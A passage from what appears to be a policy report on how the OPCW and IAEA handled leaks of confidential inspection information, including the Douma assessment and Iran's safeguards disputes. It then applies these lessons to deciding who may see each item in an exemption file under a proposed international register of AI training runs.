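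The case against Whelan was narrower. After leaving the OPCW, he continued to contact its staff about the Douma investigation and discussed Highly Protected information with them, although some had no need to know it. The investigators also found that he knew about Henderson's assessment before it appeared online, even though Henderson completed it more than five months after Whelan left.

The investigators concluded that both men had disclosed confidential information without authority and broken the handling procedures. They did not find enough evidence that either had sent the assessment to the website, so they never established who was responsible for the publication that had prompted the inquiry. On the evidence in the report, they punished neither man for the publication.

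This makes the report's reasoning on severity rather weak. It called the breaches deliberate and premeditated, and considered them serious because others had used the assessment to attack the OPCW's competence and credibility. But much of that damage came from the publication, which the investigators could not attribute to either man. The report could have made a stronger case, though only against Henderson, by relying on the USB drive, since giving Highly Protected files to unauthorised outsiders is serious whether or not anything later appears online.

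The OPCW had already suspended Henderson and escorted him out of its headquarters, two days after the assessment appeared and shortly before his contract was due to end. In 2020 Arias censured both men. He also barred Whelan from working for the OPCW again, according to Whelan (2026). The published report does not mention waiving either man's immunity.

### The organisation's case and the inspectors' case

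Most of the OPCW's case against Henderson does not depend on what happened in Douma. An inspector who ignored an instruction, misled outside experts about his authority and gave them classified files would have broken the rules even if his engineering was right. Secrecy in this investigation was also meant to protect witnesses, who could be in danger if their names became known, and outside experts, who might face pressure to change their opinions.

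The organisation also argued that both men had seen only part of the evidence. The mission did most of its analysis in the last seven months of the investigation, after Whelan had left and Henderson had stopped helping. In that period it consulted three independent experts in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy. Whelan had confirmed in writing that he agreed with the interim report. Al-Bab quotes Arias as telling governments that the inspectors "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence".

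These points help explain why the OPCW did not trust the inspectors' conclusions, but they are less relevant to whether the men disclosed secrets. Whelan's agreement to the interim report does not rebut his complaint, because he was complaining about what the final report left out.

Whelan says he tried to raise a concern inside the organisation and got no answer to it. In March 2019 he wrote to Arias that the final report had omitted the opinion of German toxicologists, who he says had ruled out chlorine as the cause of death of more than 40 victims. He wrote again in April and asked for a private meeting. Any meeting would have depended on the Director-General's chief of cabinet. According to Whelan, the chief of cabinet had been France's representative to the OPCW when France joined the air strikes on Syria in response to Douma. Arias replied in June, reminding Whelan of his secrecy agreement.

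In August Whelan emailed two colleagues who had gone with him to meet the toxicologists, to ask for help reaching Arias. The colleagues forwarded the email to the chief of cabinet, who told them that Arias's instructions were not to engage with Whelan. Whelan learned of this exchange only when the OPCW submitted it as evidence in his later legal case. The colleagues already knew what the toxicologists had said, so it is hard to see what secret about that he could have revealed to them. The 2020 report does not identify the staff found to have had no need to know.

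The letters to Arias also became part of the case against Whelan. Mate's *‘Highly Protected’*, an article sympathetic to the inspectors, quotes the OPCW's complaint that the letters contained Highly Protected information from toxicologists, which the public report had left out. As Director-General, Arias had primary responsibility for protecting such information, so it would be odd to call him an unauthorised reader. The OPCW may have objected to how the letters reached him, or to Whelan's continued use of the information after leaving, but either objection would be narrower than an accusation of leaking.

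Henderson refused to cooperate with the investigators, so their report contains little of his defence. He told officials that he was surprised to see the assessment online but glad that his information was finally public. The OPCW had declined to use the assessment in the final report, saying it concerned who was responsible for the attack, which was outside the mission's remit. It told him to give the assessment to the Investigation and Identification Team, a newer OPCW unit set up to name perpetrators in Syria, but this came too late to influence the final report.

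A critic of that report said that he did not consider himself a whistleblower, still held the OPCW in the highest regard, and wanted the disagreement resolved through science and engineering (United Nations, 2020). Part IX offers no way to do that, because it deals with who disclosed what, and the Commission hears only disputes that involve governments. An inspector who thinks a report is misleading can complain to the Director-General, who is responsible for the Secretariat that produced it. Even if Henderson broke the rules, and perhaps Whelan did too, inspectors may still need a more independent channel for complaints.

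What happened in Douma is a separate question from how either man behaved. In January 2023 the Investigation and Identification Team concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had carried out the attack. It consulted another toxicologist, who thought the victims' symptoms were broadly consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine. Mate objects that this expert considered only selected witness accounts and did not address the foam seen on victims in videos. The OPCW's statement to the tribunal confirms that the public report left out the earlier toxicologists' opinion, but it does not show that the opinion was correct or explain why the mission omitted it.

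### The tribunal ruling

Whelan challenged his punishment before the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. It ruled in late 2025, but the judgment drew little attention until Whelan and Mate wrote about it the following spring. Accounts from both sides agree that Whelan won because the OPCW had not given him due process. According to Al-Bab, the tribunal awarded him €20,000 in moral damages, compared with the €350,000 he had originally sought.

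The accounts differ on what else the tribunal ordered. Mate writes that the OPCW must withdraw the decision Whelan had challenged, and Whelan also describes an order to reverse the sanction. Al-Bab understands that the tribunal also called for the OPCW to withdraw the 2020 investigation report, though the report was still on the OPCW's website in May 2026.

*Douma. L'OPCW condannata per diffamazione*, an Italian article in L'AntiDiplomatico that relies on Mate's reporting, reports that the tribunal found the OPCW had never formally notified Whelan of the charges, given him a chance to defend himself, or handed over the full investigation report. The ruling also cancelled his lifetime ban.

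If that account is accurate, the OPCW neglected protections in its own policy. Part IX requires prompt written notice to staff involved in a suspected breach and makes the full report available to those it implicates. The OPCW did invite Whelan to its headquarters, at its own expense, to read and comment on a draft, but he set conditions that it considered inconsistent with its procedures. Being able to comment on a draft does not replace notice of the charges, and may not replace access to the final report.

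The Italian article overstates how much the OPCW changed its accusation against Whelan, at least in the published findings. It says the OPCW dropped its accusation about the leak and instead accused him of circulating confidential emails inside the organisation. But the 2020 report had already said there was not enough evidence to link Whelan to the website, and had based its finding against him on disclosures to staff. Whelan writes that Arias punished him for supposedly contributing to the leak, so the disciplinary decision may have gone further than the report.

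The judgment supports Whelan's complaint about how the OPCW treated him. It was a ruling on procedure, so it does not establish that he kept the organisation's secrets or that his account of the chemical evidence was right, though his supporters have treated it as a vindication of his views on Douma. Henderson's censure was not part of the case.

The no-liability clause did not protect the OPCW from Whelan's claim, because it covers claims over breaches by staff and his claim concerned how the organisation had disciplined him. A former inspector accused of leaking could therefore win damages from the OPCW even though a chemical company ruined by a leak could receive nothing. The reason for this difference is that an accused inspector usually cannot sue the organisation in a national court, so an employment tribunal may be the only independent check on the Director-General.

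The OPCW's response to the leaks focused on staff discipline. The Secretariat introduced compulsory confidentiality training for all staff and annual statements about their obligations. It also began comparing its policy and procedures with those of six other international organisations, and considered adding duties to its code of conduct. These measures may make careless leaks less likely, but they would do little to stop an inspector who knows the rules and believes that management is hiding something from leaking. The OPCW has not revised its confidentiality policy since.

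### When the suspect is a government

In April 2018, a few days after the deaths in Douma, four Russian intelligence agents tried to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car park next to its headquarters in The Hague. They were caught, and the Dutch government disclosed the operation that October. According to Al-Bab, Arias said it was not the first time someone had targeted the organisation.

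Russia is a party to the Convention, so Part IX applies to its officials, but the procedures are poorly suited to attempted theft. An unsuccessful attempt to steal information discloses nothing, so it does not meet the definition of a breach. The Director-General must still investigate a clear risk of unauthorised disclosure if it could harm the OPCW or a member government, but it is difficult to decide what to do after the investigation.

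A government that appears responsible for a breach must explain how it has handled the information the OPCW supplied to it. That explanation would be useful if a ministry had left a declaration in an unlocked office, but it reveals little about a plan to steal files the OPCW had never supplied. The government must also take appropriate legal action. If the four men were acting on orders, Russia would have to prosecute its own officers for obeying them. The Director-General could ask the Executive Council for further action, and the Confidentiality Commission could consider a dispute, but the Commission's recommendations would not bind Russia.

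The Netherlands was better equipped than the OPCW to deal with the operation. As the host country, it had police and intelligence services that could stop people in a car park, and it could tell the public what it had found. Part IX gives the OPCW no such powers. The OPCW can ask a member government for help, but its own investigators mainly have authority over Secretariat staff.

A day after the incident in the car park, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicly read out part of a confidential laboratory report. The OPCW was helping Britain identify the poison used in England against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. According to Lavrov's reading, the laboratory had found traces of BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people but does not normally kill them. He suggested that BZ was the poison, not Novichok, the nerve agent Britain had named.

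It is not clear how Lavrov obtained the report. If the OPCW had given it to Russia in confidence, reading it out would have violated Russia's duty to protect it. If someone else had passed it to Russia, the Director-General would have had an earlier breach to investigate. Either way, this was an actual disclosure, unlike the attempt to enter the network.

Russia may have received another disclosure the following year. On 26 April 2019, it sent the OPCW a letter about the Douma cylinders that made points very similar to those in Henderson's assessment, which appeared online more than two weeks later. Al-Bab takes this as a sign that Russia already had the document. The resemblance is some evidence of that, but Russian engineers could have reached the same conclusions from photographs, and the 2020 breach report does not discuss the letter.

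The OPCW replied to Lavrov within days that the BZ came from a control sample it had sent to check the laboratory's work, and had nothing to do with the Skripals. Lavrov had quoted a real result without the information needed to interpret it. To correct him, the OPCW had to reveal something about how it tests its laboratories that it would normally have kept confidential.

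## Leaks of IAEA safeguards information

The IAEA passes few declarations to other governments, but the reports it bases on them often reach newspapers within hours. Journalists have also obtained a draft inspection agreement, hackers have stolen data from an old server, and the agency says Iran collected its confidential documents. Most publicly known cases involve Iran, which has complained about leaks for two decades and, if the agency is right, has also benefited from some.

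### Board papers in the press

On 31 May 2025 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, sent member governments the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a confidential assessment of nuclear material and activities that Iran had not declared. According to China Daily, news organisations had the report the same day.

The source could have been almost anyone with access to Board papers. Iran claimed in 2021 that the GovAtom website had more than 1,000 users, including former diplomats whose accounts still worked. Even if Iran exaggerated, an investigator would have many suspects, most of whom work for governments rather than the IAEA.

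Some leaks only bring publication forward. The Board released the agency's 4 June 2026 report on Iran on 10 June, so a leak on the first day would have made it public six days early. Those days can still matter, because governments and journalists start arguing about the findings before the Board has met and often before the inspected state has replied.

On 2 December 2020 Iran told the IAEA by letter that it intended to install three more cascades (linked groups) of advanced IR-2m centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant. Two days later Reuters had obtained the agency's confidential report on the letter, according to Young Journalists Club's *Iran urges IAEA to ensure confidentiality of safeguards info* (2020). Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, called for better protection of safeguards information. He also promised to pursue the leak through legal channels, according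 to IRNA's *Iran to legally pursue leak of IAEA confidential report, envoy says*.

The annual Safeguards Implementation Report (SIR) has no routine release date, so a leak can disclose figures that the public might never otherwise see. Outsiders such as the Foundation for Defense of Democracies have obtained copies, and Iran has published parts of one. Iran cited the SIR for 2024 in its reply to Grossi's assessment, which the IAEA circulated openly on 3 June 2025 as the *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran used the figures to show how much inspection it accepted. The 32 countries that had safeguards agreements but no Additional Protocol in force had 100 safeguarded facilities and received 682 inspections. Iran accounted for 21 of those facilities and 493 of the inspections.

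Iran was free to publish its own figures, but a reader can subtract them from the totals and learn that the other 31 countries had 79 facilities and received 189 inspections. Iran had no special claim to that information. The harm is probably slight, because these combined figures do not identify any one country.

### Iran's complaints of 2005 and 2021

In a letter that the IAEA published as *Communication Dated 12 September 2005 from the Permanent Mission* (2005), Iran asked the Director General to protect what it told inspectors, particularly in his reports to the Board, and to consider the threat of armed attack on its nuclear sites. It also complained that Western media always had his reports before the Board met. Twelve days after the letter, the Board adopted a resolution on Iran's non-compliance. Iran therefore had a political reason to criticize the agency's conduct then, though this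 does not make the complaint false.

Gharibabadi returned to the subject in a 20-page letter, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). He objected to the amount of detail in the agency's reports and technical briefings, to the number of people who could read them, and to the Board's practice of making them public. He also complained that the UN Security Council released some reports before the Board had decided to release them, and that former IAEA officials disclosed what they had learned in their jobs.

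The letter is good evidence of what Iran objected to, but it documents few leaks. It names only one suspect, Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, and Gharibabadi did not specify what Heinonen had disclosed. Heinonen has written about Iran's nuclear programme with outside researchers since leaving the agency, but that does not show he used confidential information.

Iran has a better argument about publication. Paragraph 5 of its safeguards agreement requires consent even for published summaries, so Gharibabadi concluded that the Board needed Iran's agreement before releasing any report on Iran. He also cited a supplementary arrangement that describes what the agency may publish: a list of the Iranian facilities that contain nuclear material, and the types and amounts of material in effective kilograms. For uranium enriched to a fraction e of at least 1%, the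 number of effective kilograms is

weight × e²

The agency's June 2026 report shows how much this unit would hide. It estimates Iran's stock of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, as of 13 June 2025:

| Enriched up to | Uranium (kg) | Effective kilograms at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 440.9 | 158.7 |
| 20% | 184.1 | 7.4 |
| 5% | 6,024.4 | 15.1 |
| 2% | 2,391.1 | 1.0 |

The total is about 182 effective kilograms, the same as for some 73 tonnes of reactor fuel enriched to 5%. If the agency had published only the total, readers could not have told whether Iran had that much reactor fuel or more than 400 kilograms of uranium close to weapons grade.

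That is a strong practical reason to share the details with governments that have to decide what to do about Iran, but it does not fully answer Gharibabadi's objection to releasing them to the public. Paragraph 5 seems to require consent for public release.

Gharibabadi made 13 requests. Among them, he wanted the agency to mark its reports on Iran "confidential", leave out the detailed results of inspections, send the reports only to Board members, and stop relying on GovAtom to distribute them. He asked for an Iranian delegation to visit the agency and see how it protected Iran's information. He also asked the agency to consider a Confidentiality Commission like the OPCW's.

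The secretariat published the letter five days later, as Iran had requested, without comment. Iran does not seem to have gained much from this. The June 2026 report was still marked "For official use only" and still gave the uranium stock to the nearest 100 grams. The Board had asked for such detail the previous November, when it requested the locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium.

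### The Parchin draft and the stolen server data

The agency has also had trouble keeping its inspection plans secret. It suspected that Iran had carried out explosive tests for a nuclear weapon at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. In August 2015 the Associated Press published what it described as a draft of the confidential arrangement for checking the site. Under the draft, Iranian staff would take the environmental samples themselves and hand them to the agency.

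Opponents of the nuclear deal Iran had made with six powers that July treated the draft as proof that Iran would inspect itself. Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's Director General, replied that this misrepresented the arrangement, but that he was legally obliged not to publish it. The OPCW faced a similar problem after Lavrov read out part of its laboratory report. In September Amano confirmed that Iranians had taken samples at Parchin, and said that IAEA procedures had ensured the samples were authentic.

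The leak embarrassed the agency, but the investigation continued. Amano submitted a final assessment later that year, and the Board closed its consideration of the matter in December, as Iran reminded Grossi in its June 2025 letter.

In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo posted the names and contact details of experts who had worked with the IAEA, and urged the experts to demand an inquiry into Israel's nuclear activities. The data had been stolen from an IAEA server, which the agency said was old and already shut down. Such a list, though it contains no information about how much uranium a country has, could help an intelligence service choose whom to approach or whose email to attack. An AI exemption register would need to protect its lists of inspectors and applicants for the same reason.

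### Agency documents in Iranian hands

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a building in Tehran and removed about 110,000 documents on Iran's past nuclear work. *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen 2022), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that the documents included confidential IAEA papers. Iranian military and nuclear officials had obtained these papers between 2004 and 2006 through what they called "intelligence methods". They wrote notes on the papers in Persian and discussed how to respond to the agency's inquiries. Their proposals included falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before inspectors arrived.

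The Times of Israel's *Iran said to have utilized confidential IAEA papers* gives examples from the investigation. On 19 May 2004, Iranian officials received an IAEA document that described what the agency knew about a heavy-water plant near Arak and listed 18 questions it intended to ask. Iranian intelligence warned officials three days ahead to prepare for an inspection there. In another case, a senior official pressed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist widely regarded as head of the weapons programme, to explain why the liquidation date of a uranium mining company had changed.

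Someone who has the inspectors' questions in advance can admit what they already know and concentrate on hiding the rest, David Albright, a former weapons inspector, told the newspaper. He called the matter a "serious breach of IAEA internal security", according to Israel Hayom's *Iran used confidential IAEA reports to mislead agency* (2022). In Coe and Vaynman's model, this kind of leak lowers τ, the chance of catching a secret effort in time. A leak to a rival or the press instead makes openness more harmful to the inspected state.

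Iran sent its 2005 letter in the middle of this period. If the documents are genuine, Iran was reading the agency's confidential information when it accused the agency of failing to keep secrets.

The newspaper obtained the documents from the intelligence service of a country that opposes Iran's nuclear programme, so they call for some caution. But a former IAEA official told the newspaper that the agency's papers were authentic. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Gchine Coverup Part 3*, Israel's prime minister, Naftali Bennett, then released the set that the newspaper had used, which allowed others to examine it. This is good evidence that Iran had the papers but much weaker evidence of how they leaked, since "intelligence methods" could mean a disloyal employee, a hacked computer or a source in another government. Neither the agency nor Iran commented at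 the time.

Three years later the agency itself made the accusation, writing in its May 2025 assessment that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had actively collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, write that the documents included questions for upcoming inspections and that the agency did not discuss how Iran had obtained them.

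Iran called the accusation slanderous, complained that the agency had presented no proof, and demanded that it withdraw the charge, but Grossi did not withdraw it. According to *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, a journalist asked him whether the papers were Iranian ones that Israel had seized and passed to the agency. Grossi said no, and mentioned documents from member states and the agency's own assessments. He added that the matter dated back "a few years".

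It is unclear whether the agency meant the papers from 2004 to 2006 or a more recent collection. Albright and his colleagues write that the agency has the whole archive Israel took, and the questions they mention resemble those in the Arak document. If the agency was relying on the archive, it was confirming the 2022 reports. If it had found something newer, Iran's access lasted much longer than those reports showed, and the leak might still have been continuing.

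The accusation appears to have had little formal effect. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, but it based the finding on Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material and sites, not on the documents.

### How the agency deals with a breach

Gharibabadi's letter cites the two 1997 Board papers that set out the agency's confidentiality rules, GOV/2897 and GOV/2959, and describes some of their contents. A state may ask the agency to classify a document as "safeguards confidential", and the agency may not then declassify it without that state's consent, a form of originator control that the OPCW also uses. The rules also rely on the agency's staff regulations, which forbid employees to pass on unpublished information except in the course of their duties or with the Director General's authorisation. This duty continues after they leave,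 and departing staff must confirm that they have kept no confidential safeguards papers.

These rules set out who must keep information secret, but not what happens when a government reports a leak. The OPCW's published policy specifies who investigates, who receives the report and the possible penalties. For the IAEA, the public text of Article 15 of the Additional Protocol requires only that procedures exist. Every year the General Conference asks the Director General to keep the procedures for protecting safeguards information up to date and to report on them periodically, but those reports go to the Board.

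Iran's requests suggest that complainants have few rights. Gharibabadi asked for a mechanism for handling complaints about current and former staff, a prompt investigation of Heinonen, and a report to Iran on the findings. A government that already had these rights would probably have invoked them. But the procedure may provide for all this, and Iran may have considered it ineffective.

The agency has even less control over diplomats who pass a Board paper to a journalist. Gharibabadi wanted the agency to remind governments of their responsibilities and to investigate possible violations, but he proposed no penalty for a government that leaked. He also argued that the agency could be legally responsible for harm caused by a breach, without naming a court that could hear such a claim.

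### Whether leaks led Iran to restrict inspections

The first major cut in access after Gharibabadi's letter came later in February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and stopped giving the agency early design information on new facilities. Iran attributed both steps to a law that its parliament had passed after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, and to European governments' failure to keep their side of the deal, though the timing makes the letter look like a warning.

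Iran also withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors in later years. In its June 2025 letter, Iran defended this as a response to actions by Britain, France and Germany at the Board, and said it could not fully trust inspectors from those countries. Iran did not accuse any of the inspectors it rejected of leaking.

On 10 June 2025, an unnamed source in Iranian intelligence told the Fars news agency that captured Israeli documents showed the IAEA passing Iran's confidential letters to Israel. TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*, which relayed the story, also reports an allegation that the IAEA gave Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated.

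The material that Iran released did not establish that Grossi had helped Israel obtain the agency's files. Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* reported that the first documents were mainly the personal correspondence of Israel's envoy to the agency and did not appear to deal directly with Grossi. Grossi said that the agency had received no official communication about the captured files, according to The New Arab's *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer' to Israeli nuclear research site*. That September, Iran's intelligence ministry showed family photographs of Grossi that it claimed to have obtained from Israeli sources. Iran International reported the ministry's explanation that Israel spied on everyone, including the head of the IAEA. If that is true, Israel could have obtained the agency's files by spying, without Grossi's help.

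Israel also had its own sources. Its agents had taken the archive in 2018, and Western intelligence had discovered the secret enrichment plant at Fordow years before Iran put it under safeguards. A scientist's killing is therefore not in itself evidence that the IAEA disclosed the scientist's name, although the agency cannot rule out a leak just because Israel had other sources.

On 13 June Israel attacked several Iranian nuclear facilities, and on 22 June the United States attacked three. In a letter dated 13 June and circulated by the IAEA (2025), Iran reproached Grossi over his response to its repeated warnings of an Israeli attack. The agency itself decided on the first interruption of inspections, stopping them when the attacks began, and it withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month.

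On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The IAEA (2025) reported to its Board that the suspension would last until Iran's Supreme National Security Council determined that certain conditions had been met. The agency replied that no government could suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

Inspectors' access then varied with the wider conflict. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections at all declared facilities. On 20 November, the Board passed a resolution calling on Iran to apply safeguards fully and provide information on its enriched uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. In *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Davenport (2025) attributes the cancellation to the resolution. Newsday reported that by February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into every facility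 unaffected by the attacks, except a power plant still under construction. Iran had not let them into the bombed facilities.

Iran argued in a letter to the agency on 2 February that attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that inspections would conflict with its essential security considerations. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February. Between then and early June, the agency inspected only one Iranian facility, the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

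Confidentiality may still have influenced Iran's decisions more than these explanations imply. The Board had asked for reports on the location of Iran's uranium, and such reports usually reach the press quickly. If inspectors found the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium intact, the next report could give Israel and the United States a target. This is an inference, but it fits the security requirement in Coe and Vaynman's model unusually well, because the states receiving the information were already bombing the state that supplied it.

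The dispute over a new enrichment plant at Isfahan supports the same conclusion. Iran had declared the plant, and inspectors were due to visit on the day Israel attacked, but the agency still did not know exactly where it was. In February 2026 the agency offered to examine the plant's design on site or elsewhere, for example at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran. Examining the drawings in Tehran could have reduced the number of papers that left the country. But inspectors would probably still have learned where the plant was, and locking up the drawings would not have kept that fact out of a report to the Board.

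Leaks alone cannot explain the restrictions after June 2025, because Iran had complained about leaks since 2005 and had still admitted inspectors to its enrichment plants for most of that time. Once its enemies had begun bombing those plants, a leak was likely to do more harm. Better secrecy at the IAEA might have made access easier to negotiate, but it would not have removed the threat of another attack or resolved the dispute over Iran's undeclared nuclear work. In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

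Iran raised confidentiality again that autumn. It expressed concern that the United States had offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep its work confidential, according to The Insider's *AP*, a Russian-language summary of an Associated Press story. The concern is reasonable, because the offer could tempt anyone who handles safeguards files. But Iran said it was refusing to discuss new inspections because of the American president's threats to attack, The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reported.

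Both accounts drew on a confidential IAEA report dated 13 November, which news organisations saw the same day. The Iranian news site Tabnak published what it presented as the full text in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). It called the text an exclusive but did not name its source, who could have been an Iranian official or anyone else with a copy.

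## Which tiers an AI exemption register would need

Information that an exemption register sends to governments may leak to the press, as the IAEA's reports on Iran often do. The register's designers would have to decide, for each fact in an exemption file, whether other governments need it enough to justify that risk. Neither MIRI's drafts nor any existing treaty sorts the contents of such a file into tiers, so any assignment is an inference from rules written for chemicals and uranium. The medical model trained with 3×10²⁴ FLOP is a convenient test case because almost every item in its file is sensitive to somebody.

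### Four tests

The OPCW's Director-General has to balance four factors when deciding whether information is confidential. Adapted from the OPCW policy to an exemption register, they become four questions about each fact:

- Compliance: do other governments need the fact itself to be confident that the run is within its exemption, or would a reliable conclusion about it be enough?
- Damage: how much could disclosure hurt the developer, its government, the people described in the training data, or the moratorium?
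- Advantage: what could a rival company or government do with the fact?
- Public trust: would people outside government have good reason to doubt the system if they could not see it?

The OPCW weighs all four tests together because it uses them only to decide whether information is confidential, and separate rules determine who can read it. In a tiered register, the tests themselves must determine who can read the information, so the order in which they are applied matters.

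The compliance test should come first. If governments need the fact itself, it belongs in at least the party tier, and the damage and advantage tests can only make it less precise, for example by replacing an exact figure with a limit. If governments need only a conclusion, those two tests determine whether the underlying information belongs in the secretariat tier or the site tier. Information that would do serious harm if stolen from the agency should stay at the data centre, provided inspectors can check it there. The public trust test then moves information into the public tier if people need to know it and publishing it would do little harm.

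If tiers were assigned by first considering the damage disclosure would cause, as a developer would probably prefer, a government could keep an awkward fact from its rivals by emphasising the harm to its industry. The OPCW avoids this by treating every State Party as having an unconditional need to know any information that assures it the others are complying.

### The medical model's file

Applied in that order, the tests give the following result.

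| Information | Tier for the full detail | What wider audiences would get |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the exemption | Public | Everything |
| Developer | Public | Everything |
| Purpose | Party | Public: a one-line description |
| Location | Party | Public: the country |
| Compute | Secretariat | Parties: the permitted maximum, chips and dates. Public: a range |
| Safety results | Secretariat | Parties: a summary. Public: the tests used and whether the model passed |
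| Training code | Site | Parties: whether it used only approved methods |
| Training data | Site | Parties: whether inspectors found anything prohibited. Public: the kinds of data |
| Weights | Site | Secretariat: a hash of the finished model |

The case for publishing the exemption's existence is strong. A government that detects the medical project must be able to check that it is lawful before considering sanctions or force. Scher and colleagues also rely partly on engineers and other insiders to report illegal training, and these whistleblowers could hardly recognize a missing exemption without a list of existing ones. Competitors would learn that a medical model was coming, but they would probably hear about it anyway.

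A public list would also help outsiders look for hidden runs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests matching every publicly available model to a verifiably reported training run. If they all match, no public model came from an unreported run, but this check would miss any model its developer kept secret.

The register needs to state a training run's purpose in more detail than "medical". A model that predicts how drugs act on the body might also help someone design a poison, so governments need a description of the abilities the developer intends to train. For the public, "a model that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations" would be enough.

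Location is the hardest item to assign to a tier. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100s, but say it is unclear whether they could find one with 1,000, the number the medical project has. The register might therefore give a rival an address it could not have found by itself. But governments need the address to compare the entry with satellite images and to avoid mistaking the building for an illegal site.

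If two governments were close to war, the agency could withhold the addresses of exempted data centres. A government that had already found a suspicious data centre would submit its coordinates, and the agency would say whether the site had an exemption. The agency would have to limit the number of queries, since a government could otherwise find the exempted sites by submitting the coordinates of every large building in the other country.

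Governments can work with a limit on compute instead of the exact total. Suppose the exemption permits up to 3×10²⁴ FLOP and the run uses 2.6×10²⁴. A rival could still work out the project's maximum capacity from the chips and dates, and inspectors would confirm that the run stayed under the limit. The limit would protect the developer only slightly, because a competitor who obtained the same entry would conclude that the developer had used at most 39% of its chips' capacity, when the true figure was 34%. An applicant who wanted more protection could ask for a higher limit, but would have to justify it.

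Article XIII of the longer MIRI draft is already close to a tiered rule for safety results, since governments may see a summary and learn which tests the agency runs. The agency needs to keep the details to itself because a full record of the test would include the questions that drew dangerous answers from the model, which would help anyone who wanted to misuse it. The public needs the summary less than governments do, but would have little reason to trust an exemption without knowing whether the model had passed.

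Training code can stay on site because, under Scher and colleagues' proposal, inspectors could simply report whether it used only approved AI techniques. The proposed agency would keep a list of these techniques, and inspectors would check every run large enough to need reporting. Other governments could then learn that the medical project's code complied without reading it. Developers might also have less to hide, because the list would exclude new methods and leave them mainly the engineering that makes approved ones run well.

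The training data could include patients' records, and Scher and colleagues also give trade secrets, banking data and classified material as reasons for restricting access. Other governments don't need to read any of this, only to know that the developer hasn't trained the model for something dangerous, such as automating AI research. Agency staff can look for such training at the data centre.

The longer draft is inconsistent about the weights. Under Article IV, inspectors may not remove data from the training facility, but the government must give the agency copies of the model on request, including the finished version. Article X requires the agency to pass everything it receives to the United States and China, and states that it "does not filter or withhold information" from them. Read literally, this would include a copy of the medical model. Yet under Article XIII, governments get no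 access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Article XIII is presumably meant to prevail, though the text does not settle it. If the weights stayed in the site tier, the agency would have no copy to pass on.

Other proposals would require developers to disclose more. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a developer's declaration to the verifier would include the weights, code, training data, intermediate results, records of how people use the model, and figures on hardware use. This would still fit the table if the verifier could examine the declaration at the data centre or through equipment that kept the contents hidden. If the verifier stored it all at headquarters, it would hold the most valuable collection of AI secrets in the world.

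### Three ways to share a declaration

Under Article IV of the web draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the agency shares nothing about declared training runs unless it finds a violation. It must then give all parties enough information to judge whether one occurred.

This non-sharing clause gives developers good reason to be honest. The medical project's developer can show the agency its code without showing it to a foreign competitor, and keeps that protection as long as it obeys the rules. If Coe and Vaynman are right that fear of exposure keeps governments out of agreements they would otherwise honour, a trustworthy agency that discloses nothing about honest developers is close to ideal.

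But the clause doesn't require the agency to report regularly to other governments, so if the agency said nothing, they could not tell whether it had checked the medical run and found nothing wrong or had not checked at all. The clause also relies on the agency to notice cheating. A government with suspicious satellite images could not compare them with the declaration, and a government that had never heard of the medical exemption might mistake a lawful run for an attempt at superintelligence. Finally, the clause sets no upper limit on "enough information". If the agency wrongly decided that the medical project had broken the rules, it might send the project's code to every party as evidence.

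The clause also provides less secrecy for exemptions than it appears to. The 15 governments on the Executive Council vote on each exemption, so they would presumably learn at least what activity it covered, though the other governments would not.

Scher and colleagues replaced the clause with one that gives the United States and China everything. Bilateral nuclear treaties offer a precedent, since American and Soviet institutions checked each other under them without an agency in between. The new clause would also suit the gradual approach in the MIRI summary, in which the two countries start notifying each other of major training runs before they agree on any limits. Each of them could then check the medical project's declaration against its own intelligence. Other countries would have to trust both. A hospital consortium in Germany would open its file to the governments of its two strongest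 commercial rivals. Germany would have no right to see an American or Chinese file, though the Council may share sensitive information with other governments it chooses to invite to its discussions.

The chemical model treats governments equally, since each would receive the declaration. Its greatest strength is that no government has to rely on the agency's account of what a country has declared. If inspectors were careless or somebody had infiltrated the agency, any of more than 190 governments might still notice that the medical project's stated purpose made no sense for the site, or that the site drew too much power for 1,000 chips.

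Most of those governments, however, could not tell whether the declaration was true. If the project declared 1,000 H100s for 90 days but had 2,000, enough for about 1.5×10²⁵ operations, a small country would have no means of finding out. Sending the declaration to every government could give the impression that many had checked it when only a few were able to.

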